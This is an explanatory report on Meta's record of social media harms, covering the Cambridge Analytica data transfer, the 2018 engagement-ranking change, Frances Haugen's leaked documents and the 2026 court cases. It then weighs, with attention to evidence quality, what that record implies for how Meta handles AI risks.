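# Meta's social media harms record as evidence about its AI conduct

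## Meta, the record and the prediction drawn from it

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded it in 2004 as a social network for Harvard students, still runs it and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. In recent years it has also become a large developer of AI models. Critics argue that Meta's handling of social media, especially user data, hate speech in Myanmar and harm to teenagers, gives good reason to expect that it will handle the risks of AI badly too. The strength of that argument depends partly on what happened in each episode and partly on how closely building AI resembles running a social network.

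Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day that September. Most of them pay nothing, so the company's income depends on how many people open the apps, how long they stay, and what advertisers will pay to reach them. This is why so much of the record concerns engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to react to, comment on, share or keep watching them.

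Meta was called Facebook until October 2021. It changed its name days after a wave of damaging articles, according to *Meta's Missteps*, from the think tank New America, and some commentators suspected an attempt to blunt the backlash. Work on the change had begun at least six months earlier, though, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Introducing FBarchive*. The articles may have affected the timing, but they can hardly have prompted the idea.

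Meta had long used machine learning to rank posts and find content that broke its rules, but its move into general-purpose AI models is more recent. From 2023 it released a family of language models called Llama with open weights, publishing the trained models' parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. By late 2025 its assistant, Meta AI, had more than a billion monthly users, PPC Land reported, and Zuckerberg was telling investors that he wanted to put a frontier model (one near the limit of what current AI can do) into it. A year later Meta (2026) announced Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model", and gave the company's aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Capital spending, much of it on AI infrastructure, reached $34.91 billion in that quarter and turned the company's free cash flow negative.

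### The episodes

The record starts with a consent order between Meta and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. A consent order is a binding settlement with a regulator that imposes duties on a company for a set term.

| Date | Episode | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | The FTC finalises an order over Facebook's privacy promises | Consent order |
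| August 2017 | Myanmar's army begins driving out the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, after years of hate speech against them on Facebook | UN inquiry; partial admission by Facebook |
| January 2018 | Facebook rebuilds its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" | Company announcement |
| March 2018 | Newspapers report that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of users | Press reports, then company disclosure |
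| July 2019 | The FTC announces a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order | Consent order |
| September–October 2021 | Frances Haugen discloses internal documents | Leaked documents |
| October 2023 | A coalition of states sues over harm to teenagers | Allegations in a filing |
| January 2025 | Meta announces the end of US fact-checking and looser speech rules | Company announcement |
| March 2026 | A New Mexico jury awards $375 million over child safety | Jury verdict |
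| March 2026 | A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and Google negligent and awards $6 million | Jury verdict |
| Summer 2026 | Meta pays $459 million to end other states' privacy cases | Settlement |
| August 2026 | A New Mexico judge adds $567 million in the child safety case | Court order |
| August 2026 | Meta agrees to pay about $17 billion to 47 states over harm to teenagers | Settlement |
| September 2026 | A second New Mexico jury finds that Meta misled users about privacy and content | Jury verdict |
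| October 2026 | A judge sets the penalty in that case at $25 billion | Court judgment |

New Mexico brought two of the 2026 cases against Meta. In the child safety case, the judge who issued the August order ruled that Meta had helped fuel a youth mental health crisis, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reported. The other case grew out of Cambridge Analytica and led to the $25 billion judgment, which Meta told reporters it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Most other states settled over both child safety and privacy. Hendricks (2026), in *No corporation is too powerful*, puts the settlement of the privacy claims at $459 million, and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, describes the much larger deal over teenagers.

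These entries differ in how much they prove. A jury's verdict is a finding by people who heard both sides, though a higher court can overturn it. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta and Google both said they would appeal, and Meta said that teen mental health is complex and that no single app accounts for it, according to This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge has since refused to throw out the verdict. A settlement includes no such finding, and the $17 billion deal ended a trial in its second week, before Zuckerberg testified. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. A leaked memo proves that someone at the company wrote it, but headlines may suggest much more than that.

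### Frances Haugen and the Facebook Files

Much of what outsiders know about Meta in the years before 2021 comes from Frances Haugen, an American product manager who had worked on ranking and recommendation at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before she joined Facebook in 2019. She told the US Senate that she was first the lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage (Haugen, 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). She contacted Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on the day the company dissolved her team, Civic Integrity, as she recalled in a conversation with him published by Tech Policy Press.

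She then copied documents in bulk, wanting enough "that no one can question that this is real", as she said in an interview quoted by Snopes (2021). The Journal began publishing its articles in September 2021, and Haugen publicly identified herself a few weeks later. She also filed disclosures with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that these alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" in what the company had told investors on subjects from political division to teenagers' mental health and human trafficking. The attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska received some of the documents, Fortune (2021) reported, and redacted copies went to a group of American newsrooms and a group of European ones. Those newsrooms published more than 50 stories on one Monday that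 October, according to CNN (2021).

The Facebook Files, the Journal's name for its series, and the Facebook Papers, the name other outlets used, both refer to Haugen's disclosures. Counts of the documents vary. Gizmodo, which published many of them, counts more than 1,300. A searchable archive at Harvard, open to the public since October 2023, holds roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, the earliest from 2016.

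### Why the evidence comes from leaks and lawsuits

There are few other ways to get it. Anyone can buy a filtered cigarette and measure what comes through the filter, and Haugen reminded the Senate that independent scientists did so and refuted the tobacco companies' marketing. Outsiders can't test a Facebook feed this way, because the company's software assembles a different feed for each user from data that only the company holds. They can't see what everyone else saw or why. Haugen said that even the Oversight Board, the body Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions, was "as blind as the public".

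Court cases are the other source of internal documents, because a judge can compel a company to hand over its files. In an early example, a small developer called Six4Three sued Facebook after tighter rules cut off its app, Pikinis, from data about users' friends. The internal emails Six4Three had gathered reached a committee of the British parliament, according to TechCentral. About 4,000 pages from 2011 to 2015 also reached the British journalist Duncan Campbell, according to SC Magazine. In 2026 lawyers for the plaintiff in Los Angeles built much of their case on internal documents, and the judge in New Mexico's privacy case quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote "obviously don't encourage it" about a chance for users to change their privacy settings.

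The leaks and the lawsuits are less independent than they look. The states' suit over teenagers followed newspaper reports that began with the Journal's. According to Ortutay, eight states led the investigation behind the suit, and they include all five that Fortune named as recipients of Haugen's documents. When a complaint and a newspaper article make the same point about Instagram, they may well be relying on the same memo, in which case treating them as separate evidence would count the memo twice.

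### What kind of sample this is

Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021), citing a Journal profile of Haugen, reports that she searched the company's internal social network for cases in which Facebook had ignored concerns about users' safety. This was sensible for a whistleblower, but it means her documents are not a random sample, which limits what anyone can infer from them.

The Facebook Files can show that a particular warning existed, who wrote it, and sometimes who read it, but not how often Meta heeded warnings in general. Suppose employees at one company raised 100 safety concerns and their leaders acted on 80, while employees at another raised 25 and their leaders acted on 5. A search for ignored concerns would find 20 at each company, even though the first acted on most concerns and the second on only a fifth. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Meta knows the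 real ones.

Reporters narrowed the selection further by writing about only part of the material. New America notes that many details about the handling of hate speech and misinformation went unreported, a gap the Harvard archive was meant to fill. Haugen's legal team said in Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* that a large share of the workforce had access to most of the documents, perhaps all. A collection drawn from such documents probably contains more staff research and internal argument than private deliberations of executives. Discovery in lawsuits partly makes up for this because it reaches executives' email, but lawyers choose which exhibits a jury sees.

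Haugen left Meta in 2021, before it released any of its Llama models, and a former employee told Business Report that the company began restricting access to documents after the leak. No disclosure of comparable size covers Meta's AI work. The public therefore knows the most about Meta's internal reasoning during the years that bear least directly on its AI conduct.

The company has complained for years that leaks are selective. In Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), it wrote that the emails had been "selectively leaked" and left out much of the discussion. In 2021, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg slams Facebook Papers, defends company's record*, Zuckerberg said he saw a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively "to paint a false picture of our company", and he pointed to an open culture that encourages research and debate. That last point has some merit,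 because a company that never studied its harms would have had no such studies to leak. John Pinette, then its head of communications, added that "not every opinion is the company's position", in a statement that The Daily Wire printed. A spokeswoman, Lena Pietsch, questioned how much Haugen could have seen, saying in The Nation Thailand's *The education of Frances Haugen* that she had spent under two years at the company and had never sat in a decision meeting with its top executives.

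These are fair cautions about frequency and motive, but they give much less reason to doubt the individual documents, which none of the three called fake. Meta also holds the rest of the files and could publish them. It selects what it publishes too, and the people choosing have the opposite interest. *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), from the privacy group EPIC, reports that Haugen testified that the company had misled the public about its own research on children's safety and about how well its AI systems worked.

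### The inference

Haugen's Senate statement already contained a forecast: Facebook chose profit over safety every day, she wrote, and would go on doing so unless Congress acted. She was talking about social media. Critics who extend the forecast to AI need some further steps, and the whole argument runs roughly like this:

1. In several separate episodes, Meta's products harmed people or exposed them to serious harm.
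2. People inside the company knew of the harm, or had clear warning of it, before the public did.
3. Leaders who could have acted put growth or revenue first, or acted late, and told the public a rosier story than their own evidence supported.
4. The causes of that conduct are still in place: the same founder in control, the same source of income, and outsiders who cannot check what the company tells them.
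5. Where the causes of a company's conduct persist, the conduct tends to carry over into new lines of business.

Conclusion: Meta will probably mishandle the risks of AI.

The first three premises are claims about the past, and each episode has to be judged separately. The selection problem affects the third premise most. Haugen wrote that Facebook "consistently" resolved conflicts between profit and safety in favour of profit, but her documents cannot establish how often it did so. Individual cases are enough to support a weaker claim, that leaders did this several times when a great deal was at stake. Courts have given that claim some support. Hendricks reports that Judge Francis Mathew in New Mexico pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that the company kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. Meta's lawyers answered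 that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or suffered from those statements.

Part of the fourth premise is easy to check. Advertising still supplies almost all the revenue, and Zuckerberg's control looks secure. Xinhua reports that the non-voting shares Meta plans to issue in January 2027 will let it raise money without changing the existing voting structure. But the financial penalty for getting caught has changed. A $9.89 billion charge for the settlement over teenagers was the main reason operating profit fell 37 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A defender can reasonably say that a company that has just paid that much has learned something, though a critic can reply that $17 billion is about 8 percent of one year's revenue.

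The fifth premise, which extends the argument from social media to AI, is the one the episodes cannot prove. It is also hard to assess because "mishandle the risks of AI" covers at least three kinds of conduct.

### Three kinds of AI conduct

The most familiar kind of harm is to the people who use Meta's AI products, such as when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice or encourages an unhealthy attachment. The record should count most here, because Meta offers its assistant inside the same apps, to many of the same users, and still sells advertisers the time people spend in those apps. The harms would also resemble the earlier ones, in that they would affect individuals in large numbers and show up first in the company's own data.

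Releasing model weights is a different sort of decision, because the company makes it once per model and cannot reverse it after others have downloaded copies. The nearest precedent is the Graph API, the interface through which outside apps requested data from Facebook. There too, the company gave outsiders something valuable and relied on them to follow its rules. But Facebook could shut off an app's access, and published weights benefit researchers and small firms in a way that leaked personal data does not. The record is therefore evidence about weight releases only to the extent that the two cases are similar.

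Catastrophic AI risk means mass harm from AI, for instance through biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control. It is the hardest of the three to judge from Meta's past. Profit and safety conflict here mainly through pressure to release early or spend less on testing, because helping someone build a weapon does not raise engagement and a disaster would hurt the company too. The skills also differ, so a firm can be poor at moderating posts in Burmese and good at testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Meta's record might still show how its leaders treat unwelcome findings from their own staff, and whether they describe those findings honestly. This matters because the main public check on such risks is often a frontier safety framework, a developer's own published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Outsiders mostly have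 to take the developer's word that it followed those rules.

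## How Facebook's developer platform exposed user data to Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through a feature that Facebook had built for outside developers, not by hacking. The feature let an app installed by one person also collect information about that person's friends. Facebook had decided to remove the feature before Cambridge Analytica became interested in it, but had not yet done so when the data was collected.

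### One person's consent, many people's data

Facebook launched the first version of the Graph API in April 2010. A typical exchange with a game or quiz went like this:

1. A developer registered an app and ticked a box agreeing to Facebook's rules.
2. Someone opened the app and logged in through Facebook, which showed a screen with the data the app wanted.
3. The user agreed.
4. The app called the Graph API, and Facebook sent back the user's data together with data about the user's friends.
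5. The developer stored a copy on its own computers, outside Facebook's control.

The friends of an app's users never saw a permission screen. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed on behalf of the FTC, an app could collect some 30 kinds of data about these friends, including their home towns, photos, relationships, work history and the pages they had "liked". They could opt out only through the "Apps others use" setting, at the bottom of a page about apps and separate from the main privacy settings. By default, it shared almost everything except religious and political views and whom the person was interested in. Very few people changed it. Someone who had limited their posts to "Friends" had little reason to suspect that the developer of a friend's quiz could also read those posts.

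The FTC had objected to this design in the case that led to the 2012 consent order. Around that time Facebook added a line to its privacy page warning that friends could pass information to apps, and the department alleged that Facebook removed the line about four months after the order took effect. In written answers for the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018), Facebook described the sharing as users taking their own data to apps, including data that friends had shared with them, and said it had fully informed the FTC of this before the order. That description is partly fair, since anyone who can see a friend's birthday can write it down. But few people who show their birthday to a friend expect software to copy it, along with the birthdays of several hundred others, for a company they have never heard of.

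### The restriction and the year of grace

By August 2013 Facebook had decided to stop letting apps collect data about users' friends. It explained in an internal document that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An audit the next month found one app that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee wrote that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

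Facebook may also have taken developers' advertising spending into account when deciding how much access to users' data they should keep. The US Department of Justice alleged that in 2013 the company considered cutting off apps whose developers spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, and asking those who spent more to confirm that they needed the data.

On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced that it would restrict apps' access to data about users' friends. Spehar (2014) told developers in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. The new version removed the permissions for friends' data, and a request for a user's friend list returned only friends who also used the app (*Upgrade Your App To Facebook Graph API v2.0+ by December 25*, App Developer Magazine). Facebook's staff would also review any app's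 request for more than a user's public profile, email address and friend list.

New apps had to follow these rules at once, but existing apps had until 30 April 2015. The delay had an ordinary business reason, since developers had built products on the old interface and an overnight switch would have broken many of them. Still, friends' data kept flowing for about 20 months after Facebook had decided that it shouldn't. Facebook gave users a simpler account at its conference, announcing that "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves". The one-year grace period was in Spehar's post, which was public but written for developers.

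Cross (2015), in *What to Expect on April 30*, reported that Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps and that those using the new login asked for half as many permissions on average. But according to the Justice Department, more than two dozen developers privately kept their access to friends' data after the deadline, a few of them until June 2018. Facebook's *Cleaning Up Data Access for Partners* (2019) disclosed that Microsoft and Sony could still get limited types of friends' data through old code. The company called this "our mistake" and ended the access.

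### Kogan's app

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app in late 2013 for academic research. In early 2014 he came into contact with SCL, the British group that mostly traded as Cambridge Analytica. SCL wanted to target political advertising by personality, and other Cambridge researchers had shown that the pages people liked on Facebook could predict their personality traits. The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) points out that Kogan's app was especially useful because existing apps could keep collecting data from users' friends for another year, while new apps could not.

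Facebook had a chance to look more closely on 6 May 2014, when Kogan asked to keep his extended access for research after the deadline. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it let the app keep running for the one-year grace period, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The ICO (2020) found that Kogan's new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract to sell data to SCL about four weeks after the request.

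That summer a survey firm recruited Americans to answer personality questions for a few dollars each. About half at first refused to give the app their Facebook data, so the team added a promise not to download their names or other identifying information. The app then collected each person's Facebook user ID, which links to that person's profile. The FTC later found that Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt and did not contest the case, had deceived consumers.

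Kogan used the survey answers to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the friends, who had not taken the survey, if they had liked enough pages (usually at least ten). His team matched the scores to voter records by name, birth date and location, first in 11 states and later in the rest of the country.

Most accounts call the app "thisisyourdigitallife". Kogan (2018) told the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* that this was the name of a later version, which only a few hundred people used and whose data never went to SCL.

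### From 270,000 installs to 87 million people

About 270,000 people installed the app. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, put the number whose information may have reached Cambridge Analytica at up to 87 million. The arithmetic is

87,000,000 ÷ 270,000 ≈ 322,

or roughly 320 friends for each installer, counting a friend shared by two installers only once.

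Facebook's figure of 87 million affected users is an upper limit. The company said it did not know the exact number and had used "as expansive a methodology as possible", as TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* reported. The FTC estimated that 50 to 65 million friends of installers were affected. Kogan and the regulators agree that Cambridge Analytica received profiles of about 30 million people, or some 110 per installer. The often repeated claim that Cambridge Analytica held data on 87 million users therefore assumes that Kogan passed on data about everyone whose data the app might have collected. On any of these counts, more than 99 percent of the people affected had never installed the app.

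### Why Facebook could not get the data back

Kogan broke Facebook's rules, which already barred developers from selling user data or passing it to anyone who meant to profit from it, but Facebook applied those rules weakly. The US Department of Justice alleged that Facebook used software to check that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but did not check whether the policy met Facebook's rules. Kogan said that his app's terms of service openly allowed GSR to sell participants' data and use it "for any purpose", and that Christopher Wylie, who then represented SCL, had supplied the wording.

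Once the data had left its platform, Facebook could ban the app, demand deletion or sue. In December 2015 it removed the app and demanded deletion. Grewal (2018), in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, wrote that Kogan, Wylie and Cambridge Analytica all certified that they had destroyed the data. These certifications were only signed promises, and checking them would have meant searching the computers of people who had already broken the rules. Even a thorough search could miss a copy kept elsewhere.

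The promises turned out to be unreliable. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica first told Facebook that Kogan had shared only personality scores. He did not disclose until June 2016 that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and likes. The ICO found that SCL's staff searched for the data and deleted some of it in early 2016. They deleted more from linked databases and backups in April 2017, 16 months after Facebook's first demand and around the time the company's head signed a certificate for Facebook. Investigators also found data in private Gmail accounts and evidence that GSR's data had reached people at two universities. In 2019 the FTC alleged that others still had the data or models based on it. The FTC's settlement with Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, required them to destroy the data and any work derived from it.

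Kogan was one of many developers on the platform. The Justice Department alleged that when Facebook began looking for other misuse in 2018, it could not determine where most of the data had gone, partly because it had kept poor records. By the time Facebook answered the Senate's questions, it had investigated thousands of apps and suspended around 200, many of them apparently test apps that had never been released to the public.

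### What Facebook knew, and what it said

On 11 December 2015, more than two years before the scandal, The Guardian reported that Kogan had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and built personality profiles for Cambridge Analytica. Facebook contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day, and within days both confirmed the transfer. In a complaint, the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019), alleged that more than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers in the legal, policy and communications groups, then learned that Kogan had broken the rules. Some staff who sold political advertising had been suspicious even earlier. They had described Cambridge Analytica as a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company", and in September 2015 they asked for an investigation into whether it was scraping user data.

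Facebook did not tell investors about this. In nine annual and quarterly reports covering 2015 to 2017, it warned that developers might misuse people's data, as though no serious case had yet occurred. Its communications staff also misled reporters, telling them in March 2017, "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing."

According to the SEC's announcement, Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. Much of what the regulator described looks like disorganisation. Nobody had the job of telling the people who wrote the financial reports about violations, and the transfer never came up at the quarterly meetings meant to catch such problems. The statement to reporters is harder to excuse this way, because the SEC alleged that the communications group already knew Facebook had found a violation and had ordered the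 data deleted.

Facebook publicly acknowledged the transfer on the evening of Friday, 16 March 2018, after The New York Times and The Guardian told it they were about to publish. Its share price fell from $185.09 to $159.39 over the following week. It is less clear when Zuckerberg himself knew. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, its chairman asked when Zuckerberg had learned of the original violation and when he had learned that the data might not have been deleted. Facebook answered only the second question, giving March 2018.

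The day after its announcement, Facebook added that it was "completely false" to call the episode a data breach. Facebook was right that nobody had stolen passwords or broken into its systems. But Grewal also wrote that "everyone involved gave their consent", which is very hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody had asked tens of millions of friends. Facebook began to notify affected users on 9 April 2018, almost 28 months after it confirmed the transfer.

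### What Cambridge Analytica could do with the data

The ICO examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material and found that Cambridge Analytica's methods were more ordinary than the powerful new means of persuasion its marketing suggested. The company bought large amounts of commercial data about American voters, added Kogan's data, and analysed the result mainly with free, widely used software. Its claim to have "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults appeared to be an exaggeration. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of the company's own staff doubted them.

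Cambridge Analytica seems to have used Kogan's scores. The SEC alleged that the company targeted political advertising with them, and that some Facebook employees knew in 2016 that it was naming advertising audiences after personality traits for clients that included a political action committee. The ICO suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not establish which data went into which campaign. It concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data he gave the company was about American voters.

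The ICO's evidence could not show whether any of this changed votes. Investigators can learn from a server how a company sorted voters, but to measure persuasion they would need to compare people who saw the advertising with similar people who did not. Kogan told the Senate there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign, because Facebook's own advertising tools were better at targeting by personality. In the one study of such advertising he knew of, fewer than 1 in 100 people clicked, and fewer than 5 in 10,000 went on to buy the product. He had an obvious interest in playing down the affair, and an advertisement can influence someone who never clicks on it. But nobody has produced good evidence that the data helped a campaign.

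Some critics thought the ICO had closed the matter too soon. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had questioned the ICO argued that its final letter was narrow and neglected newer questions, such as those raised by a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters from voting. This is a fair complaint about the inquiry's scope, but it adds no evidence that Kogan's data changed how people voted.

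The case against Facebook doesn't depend on whether Cambridge Analytica could use the data to manipulate people. The FTC's 2019 penalty and the New Mexico privacy judgment both concern what Facebook told its users. Even Kogan, who thought the fear of mind control was baseless, called it understandable that people were angry about how much of their data outsiders could get.

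## How engagement ranking works, from the 2018 feed change to AI-recommended Reels

In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed, the page of posts users see when they open the app. Zuckerberg said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching video, which research suggested was worse for their well-being. He expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Within a year, Facebook's own researchers warned that the new feed rewarded people for starting arguments.

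### How a post gets its score

Each time someone refreshes the feed, Facebook's software scores the available posts and puts those with the highest scores at the top. It predicts how likely that person is to take various actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

The full calculation also includes factors that count against a post, and Facebook has said that its predictions can draw on more than 10,000 signals (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). Machine learning produces the predictions, but people at the company choose the weights.

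The 2018 change introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted engagement score that Facebook made central to the feed. Teams added up the points that users' interactions earned and tuned the ranking to increase the total. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) has the most detailed list of points. The table below combines some of those point values with invented predictions for two posts by a user's friends: a holiday photo and an insult to everyone who votes for a certain party.

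| Action | Points in 2018 | Chance for the photo | Chance for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 6% | 8% |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| "Significant" comment | 30 | 1% | 5% |

Photo: 0.30 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.90

Insult: 0.05 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.15

The user is six times as likely to like the photo, but the insult scores more than twice as high. Most of the insult's lead comes from comments. Even if every reaction to it were angry and Facebook gave angry reactions no points, it would still score 1.75.

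A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, or roughly five words. Shorter comments seem to have earned 15 points, the figure given for comments in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. Facebook adjusted the points for how well people knew each other, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers, but it did not check whether a comment was friendly. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. At 15 points each, before any reduction for strangers, those comments were worth as much as 240,000 likes.

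### Where the weights came from

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to internal memos described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

The team had little more than a month to set the weights. It based them on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and on experiments that estimated how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments. A spokeswoman told CNN that Facebook had tested three versions on some of its users before launch. She also said MSI was no "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted before.

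By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. It is less clear whether people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds.

### What staff found out about publishers and parties

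In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were going viral while its animal stories and self-care articles struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of the year, so he had an interest in blaming the ranking. But that November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. People may click on controversial stories under any system, so this doesn't prove that the 2018 feed change caused the pattern, but a ranking that rewards comments will show those stories to more people.

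Facebook's data scientists took up Peretti's email, proposed remedies and eventually got some of them adopted. Haugen therefore overstated the case when she later told the Senate that Facebook "did nothing" about such complaints.

European political parties also complained. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative after the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts of their motives, and they could have blamed the algorithm to excuse nasty campaigns, but the points did create the incentive they described.

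Outside researchers found a possibly related shift in the United States. By the first half of 2019, shares of posts by local Republican parties had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, but there was no such shift on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). The researchers could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Republican leaders had met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the feed change.

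Facebook's data scientists thought reshares were a large part of the problem, because misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. He was right, but the claim in the memos was only that the feed was rewarding people who made the divisions worse.

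### The angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook gave every reaction emoji, including "love" and "angry", five times the weight of a like, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Staff soon suspected that this would favour controversial posts, and by 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content.

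Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to four points in 2018 and to 1.5 in early 2020. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It could have acted sooner, since a plan to give the emoji different weights worldwide fell through at the last minute in 2019. But there was a serious argument for caution, because a company that discounts anger is deciding which emotions deserve an audience. One employee pointed out that angry posts might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Public relations mattered too. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff consulted the communications team on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable".

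Merrill and Oremus report that after the weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active on Facebook as before. At least in this case, Facebook did not have to give up engagement to make the platform safer.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that critics had overstated the importance of the angry emoji because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. Facebook's weekly counts of 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes support this. At five points per emoji, anger would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from those three buttons. But angry reactions clustered on particular posts, so they could raise those posts far in the ranking while hardly affecting the total.

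A separate flaw undermined Facebook's efforts to push harmful posts down. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software flagged as bad. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, while an average post scored a few hundred. A post with a score of a billion could still top the feed after its score was halved.

### Downstream MSI

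Most terms in the score predict what the viewer will do, but downstream MSI predicted how likely other people were to comment on a post or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because it was likely to provoke reactions from strangers several shares away.

Early tests showed that reducing this term for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook removed it for those two categories. The change applied only to posts that software identified as political or health-related, and Haugen testified that the software missed so many that 80 to 90 percent of this sensitive content was still ranked the old way.

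Staff working on countries at risk of violence knew about the gap. In an internal Facebook announcement, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, they wrote that the software for recognising political posts had poor coverage in many of those countries. They planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. One group of users would get a feed without downstream MSI for any kind of post. In two other groups, Facebook would slow down fast-moving reshares or demote posts that had already gone through a chain of several reshares. The team liked these measures because they didn't require anyone to judge individual posts and caught more of the dangerous material in a crisis than anything else it had tried.

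In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the work on such problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the removal beyond political and health posts. She wrote to colleagues afterwards, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She added that he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Haugen gave a harsher account in the U.S. Senate hearing record, saying that Zuckerberg would not remove the term, even in countries at risk of violence, if this had "any impact" on MSI. Stepanov had written "material" rather than "any", though, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Haugen also suggested that the reason was staff bonuses tied to MSI, but she stressed that this was only her interpretation. *Key takeaways from Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's Senate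 testimony* (Ordonez, 2021) reports Facebook's reply that she had "testified more than six times to not working on the subject matter in question". That is a reasonable point about the bonus theory, but it does not weaken Stepanov's memo, which Stepanov wrote after briefing Zuckerberg herself.

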